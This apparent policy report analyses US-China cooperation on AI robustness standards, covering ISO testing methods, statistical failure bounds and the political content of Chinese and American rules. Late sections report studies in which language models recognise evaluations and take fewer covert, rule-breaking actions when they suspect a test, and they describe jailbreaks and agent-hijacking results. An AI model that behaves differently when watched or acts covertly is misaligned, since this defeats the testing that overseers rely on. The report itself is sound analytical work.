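### Robustness as a military advantage

Safety work can add to a system's capabilities in several ways. RAND's first example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Developers use it to make models better behaved, but it works equally well for whatever values the raters hold, including those of the Chinese Communist Party. A test of a model's skill at cyberattacks can be adapted into an exercise for training that skill. Research into the inner workings of neural networks has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which are no safer but are useful to developers short of advanced chips, as many Chinese developers are under American export controls.

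Robustness needs no such adaptation, because it means performing well in bad conditions. A drone that can recognise an ambulance through smoke can probably recognise a tank too. Training that stops its software from mistaking a painted lorry for a missile launcher may also help it detect a real launcher camouflaged with paint. A state that helped a rival with this training would make its own camouflage somewhat less effective.

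Making AI more robust and controllable may also lead a rival to use it more widely, including in critical civilian and military systems. RAND compares safety technology to "seatbelts and brakes", which could help Chinese organisations drive faster and more dangerously. China might then become a stronger competitor, or it might put slightly safer but still unreliable systems into its armed forces, where they could set off a crisis. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of comparisons between nuclear weapons and AI, describes the same paradox, in which spending on safety raises the risk by encouraging faster deployment of immature systems.

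A dispute in the United States shows how poor reliability can be a barrier to military use. In a February 2026 statement, the AI company Anthropic argued that frontier models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The company refused to supply its models for that purpose but offered to work with the Pentagon on making such systems more reliable, an offer the Pentagon had not accepted. Better reliability would therefore remove one of Anthropic's main reasons for refusing. If Chinese commanders reason the same way, helping China make its AI more reliable would bring its autonomous weapons closer.

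But armed forces may not wait. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted the company's limits removed so that it could use the models "for any lawful purpose". If a military will deploy a system despite its faults, with or without foreign help, a neighbour may prefer that the system make fewer mistakes. The effect of reliability help on the speed of deployment depends on how cautious the rival already is, which outsiders find hard to judge.

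Supporters of cooperation tend to treat deployment as a benefit. Casper and Mindermann call worries about reliability and security "leading bottlenecks to adoption" of AI agents and present progress on them as a way to enable innovation. They also say much safety research can be shared with little or no competitive disadvantage, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. Both claims can be true for a company that sells software to hospitals, but they are hard to reconcile for military systems, because if unreliability is what holds back adoption, removing it helps the rival adopt those systems.

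In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, proposes sharing techniques that improve safety much more than capability. If a technique makes a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it.

The model from the previous section gives one way to try out this rule. Suppose that "25 per cent safer" means a quarter fewer failures, and that "2 per cent more capable" means 2 per cent more harm to the state when the system works as the rival wants. Sheehan defines neither figure, so this is only one reading. For the system that is dangerous mainly when it fails (*D* = 100, *M* = 10), the chance of failure drops from 0.10 to 0.075 and *M* rises to 10.2. The state's expected loss is then

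*L* = 0.075 × 100 + 0.925 × 10.2 ≈ 16.9,

compared with 19 before. The help is worth giving, unless the rival responds by deploying over 12 per cent more of these systems, which would wipe out the gain. For the system that is dangerous mainly when it works (*D* = 5, *M* = 40), the same technique increases the loss from 36.5 to about 38.1. Slightly more than half of that increase would occur even if the technique added no capability at all, simply because the system fails less often.

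Besides a favourable ratio of safety to capability, the state therefore needs to know what kind of system will receive the help and how many more the rival will build. The ratio would also be difficult to measure. Casper and Mindermann report consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest AI agents can do and what people can rely on them to do in real tasks.

Robustness probably has the largest capability spillover of any safety property for systems that have to see and act on a battlefield, where an enemy is trying to deceive them. But for chatbots, the effect of human feedback may well have been greater. Nobody appears to have ranked safety properties by capability spillover.

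The spillover also depends on which behaviour is robust. Engineers could work on making a drone stop and call for a human whenever its cameras show something unlike its training data. With a dependable check of this kind, the drone holds fire more often in fog, in smoke and near decoys. Like a permissive action link, the check restrains the weapon, and it may even make the weapon less effective. A state therefore has less reason to fear sharing this kind of robustness with a rival, though the rival also has less reason to adopt it. The check could still strengthen the rival, because commanders who trust it may send the drone on more missions.

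### What states can explain without close contact

Given these worries, RAND suggests that the safer course for the United States may be to avoid technical cooperation and instead discuss subjects such as risk-management procedures, incident reporting, the thresholds at which a dangerous capability calls for action, and how to run a government safety institute. The United States could also learn from these discussions. When RAND published the commentary in January 2025, all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing the idea.

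Much of this overlaps with the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues favour, which include company safety frameworks and a common definition of an AI incident. They differ from RAND on verification, which they consider promising and which is plainly technical. RAND also concedes that some non-technical topics could have the same seatbelts-and-brakes effect. A good risk-management procedure, like a better algorithm, may give a general the confidence to deploy a system, so avoiding technical detail protects secrets but does not stop the rival from using AI more.

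Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* goes further and proposes exchanging mitigation techniques as well as evaluations, including alignment methods and ways to harden systems against attack. That would include the technical content RAND wants to avoid. Sheehan takes a position in between, calling technical exchanges on testing "delicate but doable", but says that if governments judge them too risky, they can discuss broad approaches to testing instead.

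Ding's distinction between simple and complex technology helps sort these proposals. Making a neural network robust is complex, because there is no finished device to hand over. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that machine-learning systems remain vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to fool them, and that some experts expect this to continue without a focused effort. Mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified would be easier to share, but Bucknall and colleagues describe the available methods as severely underdeveloped and inadequate for language models and complex agents.

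Engineers have only partial remedies, which they tune to a particular model, its data and the conditions it will meet. To help a rival make a warning system robust, they would probably need to know which sensors feed it, what its training data contain and where it fails, all of which the rival would be foolish to tell them. Their advice could also reveal what they had learned from the failures of their own systems. The need for this kind of exchange made later nuclear locks hard to share.

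AI differs from warheads in that researchers publish much of the know-how. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers since 2017, although most American papers in the field have no foreign authors. Complex civilian techniques therefore already cross the border through papers and shared code, but the techniques that armies adapt to their own sensors and data do not.

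A standard can stay simple if it describes tests and records and leaves the remedies to each developer. Casper and Mindermann recommend that an evaluation report state the version of the system tested, the test environment, the task and the criteria for success. Two governments could adopt that list as a shared form without disclosing any results. An agreed procedure for stopping a malfunctioning system would be similarly easy to explain. Both are closer to the permissive action link of the 1960s than to the reactor programme, because one side can describe the idea and the other can carry it out alone.

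A simple standard does not make a system robust by itself. The Soviet Union could learn the principle of the lock and then build locks, but a Chinese developer who adopts an American form for recording failures in fog still has to work out how to make the system reliable in fog. This limits both the military advantage China would gain from the form and how much the form would help prevent accidents.

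The value of withholding technical help depends on how soon the rival would find the same answers. RAND accepts that China's skilled researchers will probably discover most of what American researchers know, so secrecy may only delay them, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, particularly if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up. Sheehan is less sure that the lead will last, and expects that some future breakthroughs in testing and safety may come from China. China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to a count by the research group Concordia AI cited in a September 2026 Jewish World Review column. The count doesn't measure the papers' quality, but it suggests that China is becoming less dependent on foreign help.

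A standard that draws on published methods carries little risk of a leak, since Chinese engineers can already read the papers. Any effect would come from persuading more developers to use methods they had neglected. The United States would lose little if those developers built delivery vans, but the standard could strengthen China's armed forces if it led more engineers to test targeting systems properly.

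## What a robustness standard measures and what it leaves to judgement

International standards on AI robustness set out how to test a system and record the results, but whoever applies them decides what result counts as a pass. An American and a Chinese developer could follow the same standard while accepting failure rates that differ by a factor of a thousand.

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee, is responsible for most of these documents. In June 2026, ISO's list of SC 42 projects showed that the overviews were largely finished, while several of the more demanding texts were still drafts.

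| Document | Subject | Status in mid-2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TR 24029-1 | Ways to assess the robustness of neural networks | Published 2021 |
| 24029-2 | Formal methods, which rely on mathematical proof | Published 2023 |
| 24029-3 | Statistical methods | Draft, voting closed |
| 25059 | Terms for the quality of AI systems | Published 2023; second edition in draft |
| TR 5469 | AI in functions that keep equipment safe | Published 2024 |
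| TS 22440, parts 1 to 3 | Successor to TR 5469 | Committee drafts |
| TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published 2025 |
| TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation | Revised draft |
| TS 42119-7 and 42119-8 | Red teaming; generative text systems | Early drafting |
| TS 25570 | Reliability assessment | Working draft |

A TR is a technical report, which only informs. A TS is a technical specification, which ISO publishes when a subject is still developing. TS 25570, the only project with "reliability assessment" in its title, was still a working draft.

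Announcements can make this work look more settled than it is. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that builds AI benchmarks, reported that 42119-3 cited its benchmarks and had reached the publication stage. But the draft went back to the committee on 30 October 2025, according to the project record for ISO (2025), and a revised version entered the approval stage only in February 2026.

ISO's draft standard 25059 (2022) defines robustness as the degree to which a system can maintain its performance "under any circumstances". No test could cover every circumstance. The 24029 series makes the idea workable by having engineers first define a *domain*, the set of inputs that the system should handle. ISO also classes robustness as part of reliability, though the two require different tests.

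### Statistical, formal and empirical methods

Statistical methods involve running a system on many examples and counting the failures. The draft of 24029-3 by ISO (2025) gives the example of a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany. Testing it with background chatter or a cheap microphone measures its robustness inside its domain, and testing it on Austrian German measures its robustness outside that domain. The developer need not promise that the recogniser will understand Austrian speakers, but users may want to know how often it fails with them.

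Engineers can measure robustness by how much performance drops under harder conditions. If a speech recogniser gets 95 per cent of words right in quiet recordings and 88 per cent in noisy ones, the drop is 7 percentage points, which would pass a standard that allows 10 but fail one that allows only 5. Engineers can also test a particular disturbance, for example by swapping neighbouring letters in a text and counting how often the output changes. For rare faults, they can run simulations that seek out unusual inputs, and then estimate the probability of a failure.

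The draft requires tests of disturbances both individually and in meaningful combinations, since a camera that works in rain and in darkness may not work on a rainy night. It also calls for a new check when a developer moves a network to different hardware, because a change in numerical precision can alter the network's behaviour. After deployment, checks continue at a frequency that depends on the risk.

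The draft recommends some of its more mathematical measures only for ranking models, not for judging one model alone. These measures are based on how well a network separates different kinds of data and on the curvature of its outputs. They are awkward for rivals to use because somebody would have to examine both sides' systems.

Formal methods try to prove that a disturbance of a given size cannot change the result. In ISO's draft of 24029-2 (2022), engineers first describe the system mathematically, then state the requirement, and then use a tool to check whether the system meets it. The requirement might be that a picture the network correctly labels "car" keeps that label when rotated by up to 5 degrees. The tool returns a proof or a counterexample, or reaches no conclusion.

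Most such proofs are *local*, meaning they hold only for inputs close to one example. A *global* proof covers every permitted input. Global proofs are more practical for systems such as air-traffic collision avoidance, whose inputs have clear physical meanings and known limits, than for networks that read raw pixels.

Statistical tests cannot offer a guarantee of this kind, but they can cover a much wider range of inputs and find counterexamples. The certification company Nemko Digital describes empirical methods as relying on experiments, simulation and expert judgement of how a system performs in practice. A test driver who notices that a car hesitates at roundabouts is using an empirical method, and may have found a fault that nobody had planned to measure.

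### Three thousand tests without a failure

Suppose that a car brakes for a dummy pedestrian in *n* tests and never fails. Its failure rate may still be above zero, but a high rate would make such a clean record unlikely. If the car fails each test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* clean tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally find the value of *p* at which this chance is 5 per cent, and call it the 95 per cent upper bound:

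(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 1 in 1,000, because a car with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. A bound of 1 in a million requires about 3 million tests without a failure, which would take nearly six years at one test a minute, day and night.

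If there is a single failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer needs roughly 4,700 tests, with no second failure, to support the same claim of 1 in 1,000.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. Three thousand frames from one drive past one dummy are closer to a single test than to 3,000, because whatever fooled the car in one frame would probably fool it in the next. The result applies directly only to the version that the engineers tested. If the developer retrains the network, the old result is only indirect evidence about how the retrained network will perform.

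Engineers can run millions of tests cheaply in simulation, but the bound then applies to the car's failure rate in the simulator. They still need road trials to find out whether simulated fog affects the cameras the way real fog does.

### A decision that survives a disturbance

Random tests show how a system copes with typical disturbances. An attacker will look for a rare one that makes the system fail, so a proof of robustness has to cover every disturbance up to a stated size.

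Imagine a tiny system with two inputs. The first, *a*, measures how strongly a camera image resembles an obstacle, and the second, *b*, measures glare. The system calculates

score = 2*a* − *b* + 1

and brakes if the score is above 2. When *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the score is 2.5 and the car brakes.

If each input may shift by up to 0.1 in either direction, the lowest score comes from the smallest *a* and the largest *b*, which give 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 + 1 = 2.2. This is still above 2, so the engineer can certify that no disturbance of this size stops the car from braking. If each input may shift by up to 0.2, the score can fall to 2 × 0.8 − 0.7 + 1 = 1.9, and the car may fail to brake. The engineer then cannot certify the decision, because the inputs *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.7 are a counterexample.

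A shift of up to *e* in each input can lower the score by up to 3*e*. The decision is safe as long as 3*e* is less than the margin of 0.5, which means *e* must be less than about 0.167.

A real network has many layers, and the tools that check it often have to approximate. Suppose a network copies *a*, which lies between 0.9 and 1.1, to two places and later subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always 0, but a tool that tracks the copies separately will calculate a range of −0.2 to 0.2. As such overestimates accumulate, the tool may be unable to rule out that the score crosses the threshold, even though it never does. This is one source of inconclusive results.

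A certificate also covers only the neighbourhood of one input. With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.5, the same system would fail at a shift of only 0.1. It does not show that braking was right, either. If the object was a plastic bag, the certificate would still guarantee only that the car brakes for it reliably, not that it should brake.

### The choices that mathematics leaves open

Both calculations are uncontroversial once someone has chosen the inputs. The table shows how four of those choices change the results. Its test results are invented. The last row applies the reliability calculation to a missile-warning system that checks its sensors once a minute.

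| Choice | One answer | Another answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What counts as a failure | Hitting the dummy: none in 3,000 tests, so at most 1 in 1,000 | Stopping less than a metre away: 12 in 3,000, or about 1 in 250 |
| Which conditions to test | All 3,000 tests together: at most 1 in 1,000 | The 30 tests in fog, also clean: at most about 1 in 10 |
| How large a disturbance to allow | 0.15: the lowest score is 2.05, so the decision passes | 0.17: the lowest score is 1.99, so it does not |
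| What rate to accept | 1 in 1,000: more than one false alarm a day | 1 in a million: one false alarm about every two years |

The robustness example also depends on what counts as a failure, which here includes a missed obstacle but not needless braking. Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1.8 would keep the decision the same under a shift of 0.2, but the car would then brake for fainter signals, including those from more plastic bags. An engineer also has to choose which starting inputs to check and how many can lack a certificate before the system is unfit to sell.

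Engineers can inform these choices by measuring, for instance, how often fog occurs on Chinese and American roads or how much a dirty lens distorts an image. But measurement cannot determine how many deaths a country should accept in return for cheaper transport. The conventional 95 per cent confidence level is also a choice. Requiring 99 per cent instead raises the number of failure-free tests needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 from about 3,000 to about 4,600.

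The draft of 24029-3 requires developers to set the pass mark before the assessment, in light of the task, the domain, the context and existing good practice, and to justify it in their documentation. Setting it in advance prevents them from changing it once they have seen the score. The draft gives no general figure, and a single figure could hardly suit both a speech recogniser and a braking system.

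In functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with functions that keep equipment in a safe state, ISO (2024) defines tolerable risk in TR 5469 as the level "accepted in a given context based on the current state of the art". Its list of abbreviations includes three established principles for finding that level, all familiar from European railways:

- ALARP, from Britain, requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, so an operator must keep adding precautions until their cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.
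- GAMAB, from France, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces.
- MEM, from Germany, starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die and allows a new technology to add only a small fraction to it.

These principles can lead to different conclusions about the same machine. A driverless car exactly as safe as the human drivers it replaces would satisfy GAMAB, but would fail ALARP if a cheap extra sensor could halve its accidents. The UN driving rules are closest to GAMAB because they use a competent human driver as the comparison. Three neighbouring democracies adopted different principles for trains, so similar differences between Washington and Beijing need not reflect hostility.

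A rival learns little from a state's claim that its system meets a robustness standard unless the state also discloses the choices behind the claim, such as which conditions it tested. Car makers can disclose these choices to a regulator. But if a military disclosed them for a warning system, a rival could also infer which conditions it had not tested. If the military kept them secret, the rival would learn only that the system had passed tests the military had chosen.

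Even if each government applies a shared test method in private, its generals can use it to ask why their engineers ran only 30 tests in fog. The method also gives experts on both sides precise terms for discussing public examples, though the terms in ISO/IEC 25059 extend well beyond engineering. Its 2022 draft lists "societal and ethical risk mitigation" as a quality of AI systems, covering privacy, fairness and respect for the rule of law. The two governments disagree far more about these subjects than about engineering questions such as braking distances.

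### Why general-purpose models fit these methods badly

The methods work best when engineers can say in advance what inputs a system will receive. In the 2022 draft of 24029-2, a domain is *bounded* if it contains a finite number of inputs. Ordinary digital colour images with *n* pixels form a bounded domain with at most 256³ⁿ members, or about 10⁷² for a ten-pixel image. Proof tools can handle this many because they treat a whole range of pixel values at once, as the calculation with *a* and *b* did. Valid English sentences do not form a bounded domain, because there are infinitely many of them.

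Limiting the length of a sentence makes the set of possible sentences finite, but nobody has a good measure of small changes in meaning, which is the main problem. Counting the words changed does not work, because adding "not" may reverse an instruction, while rewriting the whole sentence may leave the instruction as it was. A network that kept its output the same after every one-word change would meet the formal definition of robustness, but it would be useless as an assistant because it would ignore an added "not".

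Statistical tests have a similar difficulty. The bound of 3/*n* holds only if the tests resemble the conditions of use. A car maker can estimate how often its cars will meet fog or children on bicycles, but the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know what people will ask it next year, and attackers will pick the requests on which it does worst.

Agents take a series of actions towards a goal, and the number of possible paths multiplies with each step. An agent with ten options at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible paths, and a tester who tried a billion every second would need about 3,000 years to cover them all. Small error rates also add up. If an agent performs each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, its errors are independent and it cannot correct them, it completes 100 steps without error only about 37 per cent of the time.

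ISO's draft on statistical methods covers agents under *reachability*, meaning whether a system's actions could bring it to a particular state, such as a collision. It warns that tests can miss some of the sequences that lead there, and that the probability of having missed one is hard to estimate. It recommends statistical methods only where the range of possible outputs is small enough and the testers sample enough sequences, so the recommendation may cover a lift controller but not an agent with access to the internet.

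CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), the draft second edition of the quality standard, acknowledges that conventional software testing cannot always measure whether an AI system achieves the desired result. SC 42 has begun two documents that may help. Part 7 of the 42119 series will give guidance on red teaming, and part 8, which Singapore promoted in April 2026, will cover systems that turn a written prompt into text. Both were at an early stage in mid-2026, and MLCommons, which is contributing to part 8, was still inviting outsiders to suggest what existing benchmarks fail to measure.

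### How well tests predict behaviour in use

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows sizeable gaps between test scores and results in use. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked them to identify the likely condition and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to one of three language models or to a control group that used its usual sources. The models identified relevant conditions in 94.9 per cent of cases when working alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than the control group.

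The models contained the relevant medical knowledge, but users left out symptoms or failed to pick the right suggestion from the reply. Standard medical benchmarks and simulated patients did not predict these failures. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may draw out symptoms better. Still, the trial is strong evidence that a model's score when tested alone can be a poor guide to how well the model and its user perform together. The same problem could arise when a commander reads an AI system's warning.

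In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), the non-profit evaluator METR gave an AI agent 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own automated tests on 38 per cent of the tasks, though this figure is imprecise because the sample was so small. None of the solutions METR reviewed was ready to use without changes, because of inadequate testing, poor formatting or low quality. The results differed because the automated tests checked whether the code worked, while the reviewers also considered whether anybody would accept it.

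More troublingly, a model may behave differently because it recognises a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell evaluations from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, the best model scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Models spotted tests more easily in transcripts of agents at work, where unexpected behaviour can also do the most damage.

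*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents evidence that some models not only recognise tests but also behave differently because of it. The researchers trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and tested them in more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions for OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and when the researchers varied this awareness, the models took fewer covert actions with it than without it. Some of the measured improvement may therefore reflect better recognition of tests.

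This weakens the bound that clean tests can support. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 2,700 out of 3,000. The other 300 clean tests support a bound of only about 1 in 100 on its failure rate when it does not recognise a test, and the testers do not know which 300 they are. A car's braking system has no comparable way to detect that a pedestrian is a dummy, unless its developer has trained it on dummies.

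### Putting limits around a system

Functional safety can reduce the need to predict what a neural network will do. TR 5469 covers the use of conventional safety functions to protect people from AI-controlled equipment. For example, a neural network might choose how a factory robot arm moves while a simple circuit cuts the power whenever the arm crosses a barrier. Engineers can test the circuit thoroughly without understanding the network, and the circuit works the same way whether or not the network detects that it is being tested.

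Such arrangements are worth looking for because, as the report notes, mature safety standards do not deal with AI and some explicitly forbid it in safety functions. The report also lists obstacles to verifying a neural network, including the lack of a specification written in advance, limited test coverage and gradual changes in the conditions of use. The successor series, TS 22440, is to add a part containing requirements. The proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, also covers in general terms how security threats can affect safety.

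Rivals could discuss a simple limit on an AI system as easily as an early permissive action link, but it is hard to find limits that are both simple and sufficient. A barrier around a robot arm and a cap on an agent's spending are easy to define, but no circuit can detect whether the advice in a written answer is dangerous. Requiring a person to confirm an alarm in a warning system is also a simple limit, but it gives little protection if that person has learned to trust the machine.

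## Whether technical agreement can be kept apart from disputes over values

The case for starting with reliability standards assumes that rival states can agree on how to test a system without agreeing on what the system is for. Designing a test always involves judgements, but two governments may accept the same judgements for different reasons.

The *separability claim* distinguishes three parts of an assessment. The method is the procedure that testers follow, including how they recognise an error. The pass mark is the error rate that a government will accept. The purpose is what the system is for and who may use it. An assessment is separable if both governments can adopt the same method while keeping different pass marks and purposes. They cannot share a method if they disagree about which results count as errors.

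A method that can be kept apart from disputes over values can still have political effects. For example, a surveillance company could show its customers a good score from it. Many objections to cooperation concern these effects and would apply even if the method had no flaws.

### Four systems and what counts as an error

| System | Method | Pass mark | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic braking | Drive at a dummy and count collisions | How many collisions a country will accept | Protecting people on the road |
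| Face recognition | Compare pairs of photographs and count wrong answers | How many innocent people the police may stop | Unlocking a phone, finding a lost child or tracking a minority |
| Target recognition in a weapon | Show the system known vehicles and count wrong labels | How many civilian vehicles a commander will risk hitting | Winning a war |
| Chatbot safeguards | Send forbidden requests in disguise and count the answers | How many forbidden answers may get through | Withholding weapons advice, political speech or both |

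Braking is the easy case. Both governments regard a struck pedestrian as a failure, and neither objects to the purpose.

There is an equally clear way to measure the accuracy of face recognition, because whether two photographs show the same person is a matter of fact. The Chinese companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu have submitted algorithms to public tests run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. In October 2019 the department put all three on an export blacklist over their alleged part in the repression of Uighurs, an objection to how customers used the technology rather than to its accuracy.

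The pass mark is more contentious. Suppose an algorithm wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. That is accurate enough to unlock a phone, which compares each face only with its owner's. But a camera network that compares 100,000 passers-by a day with 10,000 wanted people makes a billion comparisons, so it raises about 1,000 false alarms a day. Two governments can agree on the one-in-a-million error rate and still disagree about whether the police should stop 1,000 innocent people a day.

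The choice of test photographs also involves values. An American tester may want separate results for each ethnic group, to learn whether the system makes more mistakes with Black faces than with white ones. This requires photographs labelled by ethnicity, and a developer could use the same labels to measure how well a system picks out Uighurs.

In an invented example, a weapon's recognition system is tested on 50 military vehicles and 950 civilian ones. With a loose threshold, it recognises 45 of the military vehicles but also labels 19 civilian ones as military, so about 30 per cent of its "military" labels are wrong. With a strict threshold, it recognises only 30 military vehicles but mislabels just 2 civilian ones, so about 6 per cent of those labels are wrong. Two armies could calculate these figures in the same way and still choose different thresholds, because they may differ on how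 to weigh missed enemy vehicles against civilian deaths.

People are harder to label than vehicles because the label can depend on the law of war, as with a farmer who carries ammunition for an army. China has ratified the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that contains many of the detailed rules on targeting, but the United States has not. The two countries could share a test that includes only vehicles, but they would have to agree on who counts as a civilian before they could share one that includes people.

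A chatbot's safeguards are the hardest case. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to break its rules, for example by presenting a forbidden request as a scene in a film. Testers disguise a list of forbidden requests in this way and calculate the share that the model answers. The same calculation can measure protection against terrorists, if the list contains requests for nerve-agent recipes, or how firmly the model censors, if it contains questions about the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989. The two governments agree on what an error is for cars, faces and vehicles, but here the list defines the error, and they disagree about what belongs on it.

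### Safety and censorship in Chinese standards

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" (protection from accidents) or "security" (protection from deliberate harm). CSET's translators had to choose between them for the Standardization Administration of China's 2025 national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025). The drafters' English title uses "security", but the translators preferred "safety" in most places because the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems. Negotiators can resolve this ambiguity with a glossary, but it is harder to deal with the political speech that the standard also treats as a matter of *anquan*.

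The standard developed from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document by TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" in its number marks it as voluntary, but regulators can use it when they register AI services, so developers have good reason to follow it. Its introduction says it mainly concerns services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

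An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group, violations of "socialist core values", includes incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism and harm to the national image, as well as terrorism, violence and false information. The other four cover discrimination, commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. None of the 31 risks names chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or cyberattacks.

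A second appendix describes how to test for these risks.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum for each category | Result required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content the model generates | 2,000 | 50 for each of 17 risks (values and discrimination); 20 for each of the other 14 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions it should refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the same 17 risks | At least 95% refused |
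| Questions it should answer | 500 | 20 for each topic | At most 5% refused |

The 90 per cent requirement is in the body of the standard, but the refusal rates appear only in the appendix, which is "for reference". The third bank tests for excessive refusal on topics including China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a developer cannot pass by making a model refuse everything political. Western developers test for this in much the same way.

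The overall refusal rate can hide a complete failure in one category. Suppose 20 of the 500 questions in the second bank concern terrorism. A random sample of 300 would contain about 12 of them. A model that answered all 12 and refused the other 288 would score 96 per cent and pass. A foreign government concerned only about terrorism would therefore need the score for that category.

Much of the standard has nothing to do with ideology. Providers must inspect their models for back doors, watch for adversarial inputs, keep training computers separate from those that serve the public, and reassess a model after an important update. American engineers could accept most of this, but they might be less comfortable with the definition of accuracy, which includes agreement with "mainstream perception" as well as with scientific knowledge. The standard also uses "reliability" to mean well-organised,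 useful answers, rather than consistent performance under stated conditions.

A draft companion standard on training data has the same mixture. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* notes in its introduction that the draft's idea of safety extends from physical protection to censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

China's general guidance on AI risk is easier to divide into technical matters and matters of value. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) separates risks inherent in the technology, such as poor robustness, adversarial attacks and unreliable output, from risks in its application, such as threats to "ideological security". This is close to the division needed to keep technical agreement apart from disputes over values. But the inherent risks also include the risk that "certain countries" will disrupt the supply chain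 through export restrictions. American negotiators are unlikely to sign a list of technical hazards that includes their own government's export restrictions.

Version 2.0 of the framework, from September 2025, gives more attention to dangers that also worry Washington. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the framework's warnings about terrorists obtaining weapons knowledge and about loss of human control, for which it suggests "circuit breakers" in extreme situations. The framework also keeps the Party's focus on information content. It is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer judge that controlling politically sensitive content has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules, and they do not expect that priority to change. At the time of their analysis, then, China's strictest rules for AI developers covered the subject on which agreement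 with the United States is least likely.

The new version also grades risks. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by Europe's standards expert in China, the five grades depend on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it spreads. None of these criteria mentions ideology. But regulators in each sector are meant to adapt the scheme, and a broadcasting regulator may define "extremely serious risk" differently from a transport regulator.

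### Political tests in American documents

American officials also attach political content to the word "reliable". In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order on the language models that federal agencies buy. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion "an existential threat to reliable AI" and allows agencies to buy only models developed to be truthful and ideologically neutral.

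One of the order's examples, an image generator that changed the race or sex of Vikings and popes, is an error by most people's standards. Engineers could test for that by comparing the images with historical evidence. But the order's definition of DEI also includes using concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, and no accuracy test can settle whether a model should use them. The Chinese standard and the American order both condemn discrimination by sex, but an answer that counts as discriminatory under one might not under the other.

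American policy on this point has also changed abruptly. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* contrasts President Trump's order with one in which President Biden warned that irresponsible use of AI had deepened inequality and discrimination. If Biden's officials had negotiated a joint standard with provisions on fairness, their successors might well have rejected it. Leaving values out would therefore help a standard survive changes of American administration as well as disputes with Beijing.

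The two countries' documents are not equivalent. The American order covers only federal purchases, so a company can still sell a model that fails its requirements to anyone else. The order also lets a vendor meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing the ideological judgements built into its model, and it allows exceptions for national security systems. China's standard applies to services for the general public and calls for models to refuse certain political requests.

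The most direct American parallel is an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* puts three kinds of result in the same list of findings:

- Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.
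- Under a common jailbreak, that model responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

The hijacking and jailbreaking results concern robustness. Chinese engineers might question the choice of attacks, but they would be unlikely to deny that an agent has failed if it sends its user's login details to a stranger. The result on narratives depends on a dataset of what Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) calls "politically sensitive questions", and on someone's judgment about which answers are misleading.

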